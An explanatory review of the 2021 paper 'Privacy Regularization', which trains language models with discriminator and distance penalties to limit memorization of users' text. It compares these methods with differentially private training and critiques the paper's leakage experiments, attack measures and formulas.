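# "Privacy Regularization" for Language Models (Mireshghallah et al., 2021)

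## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

Privacy regularization is a way of training a language model so that it retains less of what individual people wrote. *Privacy Regularization* (Mireshghallah, Inan et al., 2021) proposed the method at NAACL, a major computational linguistics conference. Fatemehsadat (Niloofar) Mireshghallah, of the University of California San Diego, did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. The co-authors were Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, also of UC San Diego, and four Microsoft researchers: Huseyin Inan, Marcello Hasegawa, Victor Rühle and Robert Sim.

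Mireshghallah et al. propose two methods for protecting users' text, each of which adds a term to the training loss. One term uses a network that guesses a text's author, and the other uses distances between texts. They claim that these methods protect users' text about as well as differentially private training at similar prediction quality, and sometimes better. They also claim that training is much faster and that the drop in prediction quality is spread more evenly across users.

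### Email that a model learns by heart

The setting is a text predictor of the sort that finishes sentences in an email program. Such a model reads the words so far and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "please find the report", a good model gives "attached" a high probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

Pr(x₁ … xₙ) = Pr(x₁) · Pr(x₂ | x₁) · … · Pr(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

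Training adjusts the model's parameters to give higher probabilities to the words that people wrote. Mireshghallah and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text in a vector called the hidden state.

Mireshghallah et al. measure a model's usefulness by its perplexity, where lower is better. The loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50, the same as if it were guessing at random among 50 words. Guessing at random from the experiments' 40,000-word vocabulary would give a perplexity of 40,000.

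A language model can lower its loss on the training text by learning how people write, but also by learning particular sentences. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) define memorization as a model's tendency to store and reproduce phrases or passages from its training data. For a model trained on email, Mireshghallah and colleagues give what they call a naïve example, in which an attacker types "My account number is" and hopes that the model supplies a real user's number. The risk is greater with language than with many other kinds of data, because nearly every sentence of more than a few words is unique and a rare string is not hidden among similar ones. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already got GPT-2, a public OpenAI model, to print a person's name, email address and phone number from its training text.

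However, any method that suppresses memorization is likely to make a model's predictions worse, especially for people with unusual data. *Safety in LLMs*, a set of course slides by Choi and Mireshghallah, cites theoretical work by Feldman and by Brown showing that when data contain many small, unusual groups, a model has to memorize some examples to predict well for those groups.

### What differential privacy promises

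Differential privacy (DP) approaches the problem by comparing two imaginary training runs, one on everybody's email and one on the same data without Alice's. If the two runs produce almost the same range of models with almost the same probabilities, then nobody who inspects the finished model can learn much from it about what Alice in particular wrote. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state the condition this way. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two adjacent datasets d and d′ and any set S of possible results,

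Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε sets the largest factor by which the probabilities may differ. That factor is e, about 2.7, at ε = 1 and about 1,100 at ε = 7. Suppose training without Alice's email has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a model that completes the account-number prompt with her number. With her email included, ε = 1 keeps that chance below 3 in 10,000, while ε = 7 lets it rise to about 11%. These figures leave out δ, which allows a small probability that the bound fails altogether. Abadi and colleagues want δ to be less than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the inequality with δ equal to that fraction.

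The usual way to train a neural network under this condition is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random group of L training examples. For each one separately, compute the gradient g, the vector showing how a change in each parameter would change the loss on that example.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
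3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
4. Move the parameters a small distance against the resulting noisy average.

Clipping caps how much any example can contribute, and the noise is scaled to that cap, so it can hide whether any single example was included. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and a method called a privacy accountant tracks the total. A better accountant can give a much stronger guarantee without any change to the training or the noise. For one run of 10,000 steps, each on 1% of the data, Abadi and colleagues' accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem.

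What differential privacy protects depends on the definition of "adjacent" datasets. Abadi and colleagues worked with images and called two datasets adjacent when they differ in one record. For email, a record would be a single message or sentence. But if Alice has repeated her account number in forty messages, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record weakens to ε = 40 for all forty, which is almost no protection. Under user-level protection, two datasets are adjacent when they differ in everything one person contributed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, describe a version in which each participant computes an update on their own text, and the server clips that whole update before adding noise.

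Mireshghallah and colleagues describe the DP they compare against as "user-level". But they also argue that DP protects a repeated secret less well, and that covering a pattern with n repetitions would take n times the noise. When the repetitions are all in one person's email, this is true of record-level protection, but user-level protection would already cover them, so the two statements are hard to reconcile.

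### Four complaints

The authors call DP the "gold standard" for the problem and then raise four objections to it.

One complaint about differentially private training is that it reduces utility. Mireshghallah and colleagues cite Tramèr and Boneh (2020), *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, which tested image classification. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best private network that Tramèr and Boneh knew of classified 66.2% of the images correctly at ε = 7.53. They matched it at ε = 2.6 with a simple linear classifier on hand-designed features. When they instead used features from a network trained on public images, accuracy rose to 92.7% at ε = 2. Their results therefore support a narrower complaint, that private training loses a lot of accuracy when a model has to learn everything from the private data. Mireshghallah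 and colleagues report no experiment that starts from public text, which later work on language models did successfully. Their own differentially private model, at ε of about 7, had a perplexity of 650, far too high for a usable predictor.

They also object that DP training is slow and awkward to tune, citing two papers. In *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2016) attributed the absence of private SGD from major database systems to its poor accuracy and the computation and development work it required. For models simpler than neural networks, they proposed adding noise only once, at the end of training. In *Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization*, Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath (2020) trace the slowness to the first step of DP-SGD, which needs a separate gradient for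 each example. Graphics processors are fast because they handle many examples at once, but the usual software returns only the average gradient. DP-SGD may therefore have to process the examples one by one, which can make training up to 100 times slower.

But the main result of Subramani and colleagues is that better software removes most of this overhead. One pass over the data with an LSTM took 3.6 seconds without privacy, 407 seconds with the best existing private software and 8.2 seconds with theirs. Mireshghallah and colleagues, who measured a roughly sixteenfold slowdown, used micro-batching, an older shortcut that averages small sets of examples before clipping them. Subramani and colleagues left it out of their tests because it needs extra noise for the same privacy guarantee and generally reduces accuracy significantly.

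The complaint about tuning has held up better. DP-SGD adds a clipping threshold and a noise level to the usual settings, and the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) still lists high sensitivity to such choices among DP-SGD's drawbacks. Each trial run on the private data also leaks a little information about it, and Tramèr and Boneh note that most researchers, themselves included, don't count this leakage in the ε they report.

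The complaint that DP hurts under-represented users has the clearest mechanism. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a digit classifier on only 500 examples of the numeral 8 and several thousand of each other digit. Without DP, the model classified 97% of the 8s correctly. With DP at ε = 6.23, it classified 77% correctly, while accuracy on the numeral 2 fell only from 99% to 98%. A batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s. Early in training, the average gradient for the 8s was more than four times as long as for common digits, so clipping removed most of it, and the noise obscured much of what remained.

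Their evidence on text is less clear. They trained a next-word LSTM on posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Compared with the ordinary model, the private one did worse for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about the same for people with large vocabularies, and much better for people with very small ones. That last result is partly an artefact, because preprocessing had turned those users' emoji into a single symbol that is trivial to predict.

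Mireshghallah and colleagues cite *Neither Private Nor Fair* (Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2020) for the same complaint. It reports unequal losses in a smile detector even at a loose ε of 16.2 and with a minority as large as 30% of the data. Stricter privacy did not always widen the gap, because at ε = 1.15 the detector was often so poor for everyone that the two groups' results were closer together. Mireshghallah and colleagues also warn of "financial and societal ramifications", citing *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* (Pujol, McKenna and colleagues, 2019), which simulated how noise in published statistics would affect voting-rights benefits, federal funding and seats in parliament. Those harms are serious, but they come from noisy statistics, so a text predictor is only analogous.

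The remaining complaint, which motivates the new method, is that DP protects everything about a record to the same degree, so a remark about the weather gets as much noise as an account number. Mireshghallah and colleagues write that the guarantee "cannot be relaxed to protect only certain attributes", and they present this as the reason for the lost utility. They cite no source for the limitation. For the lost utility they cite Tramèr and Boneh, who attribute it to the quality of the features and the amount of data. The claim that the guarantee cannot be relaxed is fair for DP-SGD but too strong for DP in general. As Abadi and colleagues point out, each application defines adjacency for itself, so one could in principle define it by a change in a single attribute. That would be hard for free text. Choi and Mireshghallah ask in their slides whether a record is a word, a sentence or a thousand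 tokens, and whose data a quotation is.

### What the authors gave up

Mireshghallah and colleagues assume a weaker attacker than Abadi and colleagues did, in exchange for a method that is more selective and needs less computation. Abadi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training procedure, holds the model's parameters and perhaps controls all of the training data except the record under attack. Mireshghallah and colleagues' attacker has finite data, computing power and side information, and tries to recover sensitive information about users from the trained model.

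This is reasonable in that real attackers do have limits, and a proof at a privacy budget that ruins the product protects nobody if the company then trains without DP. But "Privacy Regularization" never specifies the attacker's limits, so there is nothing to prove, and the only available evidence is that particular attacks failed. Choi and Mireshghallah write in their slides, "An unsuccessful attack does not mean lack of leakage!" Subramani and colleagues, whom the 2021 paper cites for the slowness of DP, also warn that many best-effort privacy methods have turned out not to be private. Mireshghallah and colleagues say that anyone deploying their models would need to verify further that users' privacy is safe.

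Mireshghallah et al. also narrow what they protect to one sensitive attribute, the author's identity. They aim to stop anyone from linking the model's final hidden state for a text to the person who wrote it. They say they do not target membership inference, in which an attacker decides whether a given text was in the training data. This is a large exception, because if a clinic trained a model on its patients' messages, confirming that a message was in the training set would reveal that its writer was a patient, even if the model never repeated a word of it. Membership is also what the DP inequality limits most directly, since it compares training with a record to training without it.

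"Privacy Regularization" appeals to European law to justify its choice to protect authorship. It says that its idea of linkability matches what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, means by "linked and linkable information", and cites *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection authorities, wrote the opinion under the directive that preceded the GDPR. The opinion defines linkability as the ability to link at least two records about the same person or group. This is related to matching a text with its author, since a model whose hidden states reveal authorship would let someone group one person's messages together.

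But linkability is only one of three risks in the opinion. The others are singling out, which means isolating the records of one individual, and inference, which means deducing one attribute from others. The Working Party requires effective anonymisation to prevent all three. It has a separate word, pseudonymisation, for measures that merely reduce the link between data and a person's original identity, and it calls them useful for security but not a form of anonymisation. Its example is close to the email case. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of more than 650,000 users with a number in place of each user's ID, and people identified some of the users anyway. (The Working Party does not exempt DP either. It treats the results of differentially private queries as personal data for as long as the data controller keeps the original records.)

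European regulators are revising this guidance. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version is to replace the 2014 opinion, and whether data count as anonymous will depend on who holds them and what that party can realistically do with them. This test is closer to assuming an attacker with limited means, but the draft still keeps linkage as one of three criteria, as Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* explains.

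## How do the two regularizers work?

For both methods, Mireshghallah and colleagues write the language model's loss as

L = L_word + λ · L_privacy

L_word is the next-word loss, and L_privacy is a penalty that rises as the model's hidden states reveal more about who wrote each text. λ sets the penalty's weight. At λ = 0, the model trains on the next-word loss alone. A very large λ would produce a model that hides authorship but predicts words badly. The paper gives no value of λ for either method, which makes its results hard to reproduce.

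The penalty acts on one vector per text, the last hidden state h, which Mireshghallah and colleagues treat as the model's representation of the whole text.

Two papers from 2018 had used similar penalties for a different purpose. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, trained sentiment classifiers whose hidden vectors concealed the author's age, gender or location. On reviews from five countries, a discriminator named the right country 53.4% of the time without the penalty and 22.1% with it, when guessing would give 20%. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, considered an attacker who intercepts the vector that a user's device sends to a cloud service. They say explicitly that they protect new texts and not the training data. Mireshghallah and colleagues carry the idea over to the training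 data of a language model. (The earlier papers offer little guidance on λ: Li and colleagues set their weight to 0.001, while Coavoux and colleagues used 0.1 for one penalty and 1 for two others.)

### The discriminator version

The discriminator is a small network that takes the 550 numbers in h and gives each of the M authors in the training data a probability of having written the text. Training alternates between two updates:

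1. The discriminator's update. The language model reads a text by author y and produces h, and the discriminator turns h into a set of probabilities p. Its loss is −log p(y), which is small when it gives the true author a high probability. This update changes only the discriminator's parameters.
2. The language model's update. The discriminator's parameters now stay fixed, and the privacy loss is −(1/M) Σ log p(c), where the sum runs over all M authors c. The gradient of this loss passes back through the discriminator to h, and from h to the parameters of the language model that produced it.

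Mireshghallah and colleagues describe the privacy loss as the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the uniform distribution u and p. It is that divergence plus a constant:

KL(u‖p) = Σ (1/M) · log[(1/M) / p(c)] = −log M − (1/M) Σ log p(c)

L_privacy = KL(u‖p) + log M

The constant has no effect on training. Since the divergence is zero only when p is uniform, the loss has its minimum, log M, when the discriminator gives every author the same probability. (A diagram in Mireshghallah and colleagues' published version labels the loss with the divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖u). Both have their minimum at the uniform distribution, but KL(p‖u) can never exceed log M, whereas the loss in the equation grows without limit as any author's probability approaches zero.)

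Suppose Alice, one of four authors, wrote the text. If the discriminator gives each author a probability of 0.25, the privacy loss is log 4, or 1.386 using natural logarithms. If it gives Alice 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the loss is (0.163 + 3 × 2.996) / 4, or about 2.29. The language model can lower its loss by changing h so that the discriminator's probabilities move closer to uniform.

A simpler design, used by Li and colleagues, gives the model the discriminator's loss with the sign reversed. This rewards the model for driving the true author's probability to zero. If the discriminator gave Alice, the true author, 0.001 and the others 0.333 each, the reversed loss would be −6.9, far better than the −1.386 for a uniform guess. But if the discriminator always rules out the true author, one could identify the author by picking the person with the lowest probability. The loss used by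 Mireshghallah and colleagues is 2.55 in this case, which is worse than for the confident correct guess.

The drawback of this version is that the discriminator grows with the number of authors. Its hidden layer has 1,000 units, so it needs 550 × 1,000 weights for the input h and another 1,000 for every author. That makes 650,000 parameters for the 100 authors in the paper's email data and 10.55 million for the 10,000 in its Reddit data, compared with 55 million in the language model. With a million authors, it would need about a billion parameters. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that a narrower hidden layer might limit the growth, but they did not test this.

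### The distance version

The other regularizer reverses the triplet loss, a standard tool in face recognition, and needs no discriminator or extra parameters. In *FaceNet* (2015), a network turns each photograph into a vector, and training compares an "anchor" photograph with another of the same person and one of a stranger. The loss is the squared distance from the anchor to the same person's photograph, minus the squared distance to the stranger's, plus a margin. Minimizing it pulls photographs of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. Once the stranger's squared distance is larger by at least the margin, the loss is set to zero and the triplet has no further effect.

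Mireshghallah and colleagues want the opposite arrangement, so they swap the two distances:

L_privacy = ‖h_x − h_other‖² − ‖h_x − h_same‖²

The penalty is the squared distance from h_x to h_other minus the squared distance from h_x to h_same, where h_x is the hidden state of the anchor text, h_other that of a text by a different author, and h_same that of another text by the same author. It omits the margin and the floor at zero used in the standard triplet loss. For example, suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, with Alice's texts at (0, 0) and (0.1, 0) and Bob's at (0.6, 0.8). The squared distance from Alice's first text is 1 to Bob's text and 0.01 to her second, so the penalty is 0.99. If training moves Bob's text to (0.3, 0.4) and Alice's second text to (0.3, 0), the squared distances become 0.25 and 0.09, and the penalty falls to 0.16.

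The paper contradicts itself on the signs in the penalty for whole batches. The text describes adding the distance when two texts have different authors and subtracting it when they have the same author, which agrees with the formula above. But the equation printed for batches has the opposite signs, in both the preprint and the published version. With those signs, the penalty in the example would rise from −0.99 to −0.16. Training would gather each author's texts together and separate the authors, as in face recognition, so h would reveal authorship more clearly. The printed equation is probably a misprint, because the other formula and the verbal descriptions all agree. Anyone who implemented the method from that equation would build the reverse of what was intended.

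In practice, Mireshghallah and colleagues draw a baseline batch of 100 texts and a second, "auxiliary" batch at each step, run both through the language model, and compare the texts in matching positions, rather than picking out triplets. The extra pass through the model makes this regularizer the slower of the two. It also needs enough pairs by the same author. With 100 equally prolific authors and random pairing, 99 of every 100 pairs would have different authors, so the penalty would mostly pull all texts together regardless of author.

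To address this, they fill each batch with texts by a single user. They also tried mixed batches, but report that single-user batches worked better for both regularizers, partly because the discriminator learns an author's habits faster. They also say that single-user batches make the auxiliary batch more likely to come from the same user, but that depends on how they choose it, which they do not describe. If they choose the two batches independently, same-author pairs are still 1 in 100 overall, but they all occur when both batches happen to come from the same user.

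Even with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the distance penalty controls less than an ideal discriminator would. Let m be the average of an author's hidden states and V their average squared distance from m. For an anchor by Alice and a comparison text by Bob, with all texts drawn independently, the expected penalty is

V_Bob − V_Alice + ‖m_Alice − m_Bob‖²

If every author serves as anchor equally often, the V terms cancel, leaving the squared distance between the authors' averages. Training can reduce this distance to zero without removing other differences between the authors. Suppose that in one coordinate half of Alice's hidden states have the value −0.5 and half have 0.5, while all of Bob's have 0. Their averages are equal, so the penalty is zero, but that coordinate still tells the two apart every time. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found something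 similar with chest X-rays, where a method that aligned such summary statistics across groups still left demographic information recoverable.

The triplet term, which Mireshghallah and colleagues call "novel", closely resembles a penalty that Coavoux and colleagues had named "declustering". Both act on squared distances between hidden vectors according to whether the texts' authors share private attributes, and Mireshghallah and colleagues use the name "declustering" for their own method on a conference poster. The formula that Coavoux and colleagues print appears to have the same sign error, since it pulls together texts whose authors share all their attributes, while their description calls for pushing them apart. In their experiments, declustering raised an attacker's average error by 7.6 percentage points on Danish reviews but lowered it by 18.2 points on French ones when the classifier's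 input included the author's age and gender. With the text alone as input, the effect on privacy ranged from almost nothing to 2.2 points.

### Can a model hide the author and keep the secret?

The attacker in Coavoux and colleagues' work reads the vector, so their whole task was to keep an attribute from being recovered from it. In the email case, the attacker types a few words and reads the model's predictions. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore call the link between h and the author a "proxy" for what they want to prevent, and weakening that link may not prevent it.

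Suppose every training email ended with the same end marker. An LSTM could learn to clear its hidden state at the marker, which would make h identical for every email. The discriminator could then do no better than chance, and all the distances would be zero. But the model could still complete "My account number is" with Alice's number, because that prediction uses the hidden state after "is", in the middle of the email, where neither penalty measures anything. Neither penalty acts directly on the output layer either, which turns hidden states into word probabilities.

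This is an extreme case, and there is reason to expect some protection in practice, because the gradient from h runs back through all the earlier words of the text. If only Alice ever wrote a certain string, its traces in the later hidden states identify her. A model that learns to suppress those traces may also store the string less well, though only an experiment can show how much less.

The argument is weaker for transformers, which have since replaced LSTMs in most language models. An LSTM carries information from word to word only through a running state, whereas a transformer can directly use its representations of all the earlier words. Mireshghallah and colleagues say that their approach would also work for transformers, using the vector for a special token that represents the whole text. But models that generate text from left to right usually have no such token, and one placed at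 the start would contain no information about the words after it.

Secrets that many people share pose a more basic problem. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), which Mireshghallah co-wrote, gives the example of a company credit card number that employees repeatedly send one another. If all 100 employees in the training data have typed the number, it doesn't help identify who wrote a given email, so neither regularizer trains the model to suppress it, even though it is still secret from everyone outside the company. The 2022 paper's other examples include the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed privately for over a year before publication, and a divorce that Alice mentions to Bob and Bob mentions to Charlie. Hiding that Bob wrote his message would not by itself protect Alice.

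Conversely, an unusual greeting or a fondness for semicolons can identify an author without being sensitive, and both regularizers would work to remove it. They are selective, as the authors wanted, but they target whatever is distinctive about a writer, which overlaps only partly with what the writer would want to keep private.

### Training a new discriminator

Even the narrower goal of hiding the author is hard to verify. Training only requires that the current discriminator be unable to identify the author from h. If that discriminator does no better than chance, h may contain no trace of the author, or it may contain a trace that this particular network failed to find.

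Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that the difference matters. They trained an LSTM to classify tweets by sentiment while an adversary, a discriminator of the usual kind, tried to predict the author's race from the last hidden state. (The race labels were assigned automatically from dialect and location.) The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0% (chance was 50%). They then froze the LSTM and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same hidden states. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, the figure had been 64.5%, so the adversarial training removed only some of the information. In three other combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached between 57.3% and 63.1%.

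Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, larger values of λ, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the leakage of race to 54.8%, but with ten, the classifier could not learn to predict sentiment. They also criticized Li and colleagues for reporting only the accuracy of the discriminator used in training. Coavoux and colleagues, by contrast, had trained a new attacker from scratch.

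The best-known reply, which Elazar co-wrote, came a year later. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments on age and gender, then tried the new classifiers on other collections of text, where accuracy mostly dropped to about 50%. They concluded that the classifiers had relied on accidental patterns in one sample of tweets, which would not bias the model's decisions about new text. They did not dispute that adversarial training can fail to remove an attribute. Their finding is reassuring for fairness but much less so for privacy, because the worry about memorized email is precisely about patterns that exist only in the training sample.

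Later work also reports problems with adversarial training. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing bias from text classifiers, reports that it was too unstable to use in its setting and says that newer techniques handle leaked attributes better. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* used a group of adversaries in its 2026 X-ray experiments and could still recover demographic information, with scores of 0.52 to 0.77 depending on the settings. Guessing would score 0.5, and the score for the ordinary model was 0.96.

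Mireshghallah and colleagues changed Li and colleagues' loss to aim for a uniform guess, but this weakness remains because the guess still comes from one particular discriminator. They do not report how often their discriminator named the right author by the end of training, or whether a new discriminator could do better. They tested the finished models by trying to extract training text from them.

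## What did the experiments find?

Mireshghallah and colleagues planted artificial secrets in the training text and measured how much of each secret they could recover from the trained models. They compared ordinary training, DP-SGD and two regularizers, the discriminator and the distance penalty. In most tests, models trained with either regularizer leaked about as much as the DP models or less. But the DP models were trained with too little noise to provide a meaningful privacy guarantee.

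### The data and the planted secrets

Every experiment used a two-layer LSTM language model with 55 million parameters. One dataset was a subset of the Avocado corporate email collection, with 60,000 samples from 100 users. The other had 3 million samples from 10,000 Reddit users. The authors removed named entities, such as people's names, from the email, then trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

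Each planted secret, or canary, was a sequence of five random words from the 40,000-word vocabulary. Every Avocado user got 14 different canaries. One appeared once, another twice, and so on up to 10 times, and the other four appeared 20, 30, 40 and 50 times, for a total of 195 insertions per user and 19,500 overall. Since 80% of Avocado is 48,000 samples, about 29% of the training sequences would have been random words if the canaries were added to that split. The share of words would be smaller, because most emails are longer than five words. Each Reddit user got only five canaries, to avoid contaminating the data, and these appeared 1, 2, 5, 6 and 20 times. By the same calculation, they would still have made up about 12% of the sequences.

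### Exposure

The main measure of leakage comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. They rank the canary against every sequence it might have been, in order of the probability the model gives them, and define

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of possible sequences. A canary halfway down the list has an exposure of 1, and one in the top thousandth has an exposure of about 10. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying candidates in order. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which warns that its values depend on the set of candidates.

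Five words from a vocabulary of 40,000 give about 10²³ possible canaries, so exposure calculated from a canary's exact rank can't exceed 5 × log₂ 40,000, or about 76 bits. Yet the vertical axis of the Avocado plots in the published version runs to 200. Mireshghallah and colleagues probably used an estimate by Carlini and colleagues, because nobody can rank 10²³ sequences. This method scores a random sample of candidates, fits a smooth curve to the scores, and calculates how far out in the curve's tail the canary lies. The estimate has no upper limit, which helps to distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead of the rest.

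An attacker would guess both of those canaries first, though. When Carlini and colleagues tested this with a cap of about 30 bits, they could always extract the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. If the same holds for Avocado, a defence that lowered a canary's estimated exposure from 150 to 100 would not protect it, but lowering it from 90 to 60 would. The published plots show averages over users, so readers can't tell how many canaries fell below the threshold.

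### The tab attack

The other measure is the tab attack, named after the key that accepts a suggestion in an email program. It comes from *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (Inan, Ramadan and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with "Privacy Regularization". The attacker sees the model's top suggestion for the next word but not the probabilities. Mireshghallah and colleagues enter the first word of a canary and count the attack as successful only if the model supplies all the remaining words.

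Anyone with access to the email program could run this test, so it is realistic, but it can miss secrets that the model has memorized. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The model ranked that number first among a billion, but it predicted 0 as the most likely first digit. Someone who just accepted the suggestions would have missed the secret, although a better search would have found it.

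The authors also ran the tab attack on "real canaries". For each user, they chose the training text with the highest perplexity under an undefended model, hypothesizing that surprising text is more likely to be sensitive. They don't report checking whether the chosen texts were sensitive. If that model had trained on the texts, this procedure would also favour the ones it had memorized least. Carlini and colleagues used a more direct test, looking for credit card and social security numbers that employees of the energy company Enron had sent in emails. They extracted three of the ten numbers they list.

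### What leaked

To compare leakage at similar usefulness, the authors trained the models to the following perplexities on test text:

| Experiment | No defence | DP | Discriminator | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avocado, high perplexity | 103.5 | 93.5 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| Avocado, low perplexity | 51.3 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Reddit | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 97.6 |

The undefended model had the highest exposure in all three experiments. For canaries that appeared more than nine times, the regularizers gave lower exposure than DP, especially in the high-perplexity Avocado experiment. For canaries that appeared less often, the regularizers and DP were comparable. On Reddit, the claim about more than nine repetitions is based on only one canary, which appeared 20 times.

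The Reddit results are the best evidence that the regularizers reduce leakage. All four models were within one point of each other in perplexity, but the undefended model leaked the most.

The low-perplexity Avocado experiment is less convincing because the undefended model predicted text much better than the defended ones, with a perplexity of 51.3 against about 69. Carlini and colleagues found that exposure rises while a model is still improving on new text, so an undefended model that stopped training at 69 would probably have memorized less, but the experiments did not include one. In the high-perplexity experiment, the undefended model stopped after less than one pass over the data, and the tab attack recovered very few of the planted canaries from it. Some of the regularizers' apparent benefit at low perplexity could therefore come from the models having learned less.

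At low perplexity, the undefended model leaked most of the planted canaries under the tab attack. The regularized models leaked less than the DP model, and their advantage was larger for planted canaries than for real ones. The comparison with DP is fairer because the three defended models had almost the same perplexity.

At high perplexity, the attack recovered more real canaries than planted ones. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute this to real text following grammatical rules. But a model may be able to complete grammatical text that it never saw. Inan and colleagues found that a model trained only on news articles correctly predicted 159 sequences that each occurred in just one Reddit user's posts. Mireshghallah and colleagues report no comparable check for their real canaries. The planted canaries don't need one, because each is four random words that a model could not guess without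 having seen them.

The training perplexities are less favourable to the regularizers. In the low-perplexity experiment, the DP model's perplexity was 9% higher on test text than on training text. The gap was 22% with the discriminator, 26% with the distance penalty and 39% with no defence. The authors don't say whether the training figures include the canaries, which could distort them. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the regularized models still predict training text quite a bit better than new text. Membership inference attacks rely on that difference, though the authors do not target them.

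### Speed and the effect on different users

With the discriminator, one pass over the data took 1.06 times as long as in normal training. It took 1.80 times as long with the distance penalty and 16.44 times as long with DP. The authors don't say how many passes each model needed, so these figures don't show total training time.

To test whether the methods treat users equally, the authors compared the five Avocado users with the most samples to the five with the fewest. They measured how much each method raised each user's perplexity over that of an undefended model. The increases in the two groups differed by 29 points with DP and 7 with the regularizers. The direction of this difference fits the mechanism that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described, in which clipping removes most of the signal from rare data.

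Five users per group is a very small sample, so one person with unusual emails could account for much of the gap. The canaries also complicate the comparison. Each user got 195 insertions regardless of how much they had written, while the average user had about 480 real training samples. For the five users with the fewest samples, the random-word canaries could have outnumbered the real samples.

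### How much noise did the DP models have?

Mireshghallah and colleagues tracked the privacy of their DP models with Gaussian differential privacy, which expresses a guarantee as a single number, μ. The guarantee is that finding out whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as telling whether a single random draw came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap heavily at μ = 1 and hardly at all at μ = 10. The DP models in the experiments had a μ of about 10²⁰, which the researchers acknowledge is practically an infinite ε.

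They report neither the noise level nor the clipping threshold. But they cite Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, for their privacy accounting, and a formula from that paper makes it possible to estimate the noise:

μ = p · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

Here p is the chance that a given record is in a batch, T is the number of training steps, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise as a multiple of the clipping threshold. When μ is very large, this gives

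σ ≈ 1 / √(2 · ln(μ / (p√T)))

With batches of 100 from 48,000 samples, p is about 0.002. If we assume ten passes over the data, training takes 4,800 steps, so p√T is about 0.14 and σ is about 0.10. One pass or a hundred would also give a σ of about 0.10.

That is roughly a tenth of the usual amount. Bu and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 1.3 on images of handwritten digits. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) says that a value of about 1 typically gives a reasonable guarantee.

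(The figure of 10²⁰ probably exaggerates the problem, since the formula is an approximation for many steps that each leak very little, and steps with σ = 0.1 leak a lot. A cruder bound, which ignores the random choice of batches, is μ ≤ √T/σ, or about 700 here. But that still corresponds to an ε of more than 200,000.)

The DP models were therefore a heuristic defence too. They were still a serious competitor, because clipping gradients and adding a little noise can greatly reduce memorization even without a useful privacy guarantee. Carlini and colleagues trained a small model with DP at ε = 10⁹ and measured an exposure of 2.8 for a canary that reached 31 without DP. However, they planted only one canary, not thousands of insertions. Mireshghallah and colleagues show that their regularizers can beat DP-SGD with the noise set very low, but their experiments provide almost no evidence about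 how much a model with a real DP guarantee would leak.

### The model with a perplexity of 650

The only result that the authors give for a stronger guarantee is the perplexity of 650 at ε of about 7.

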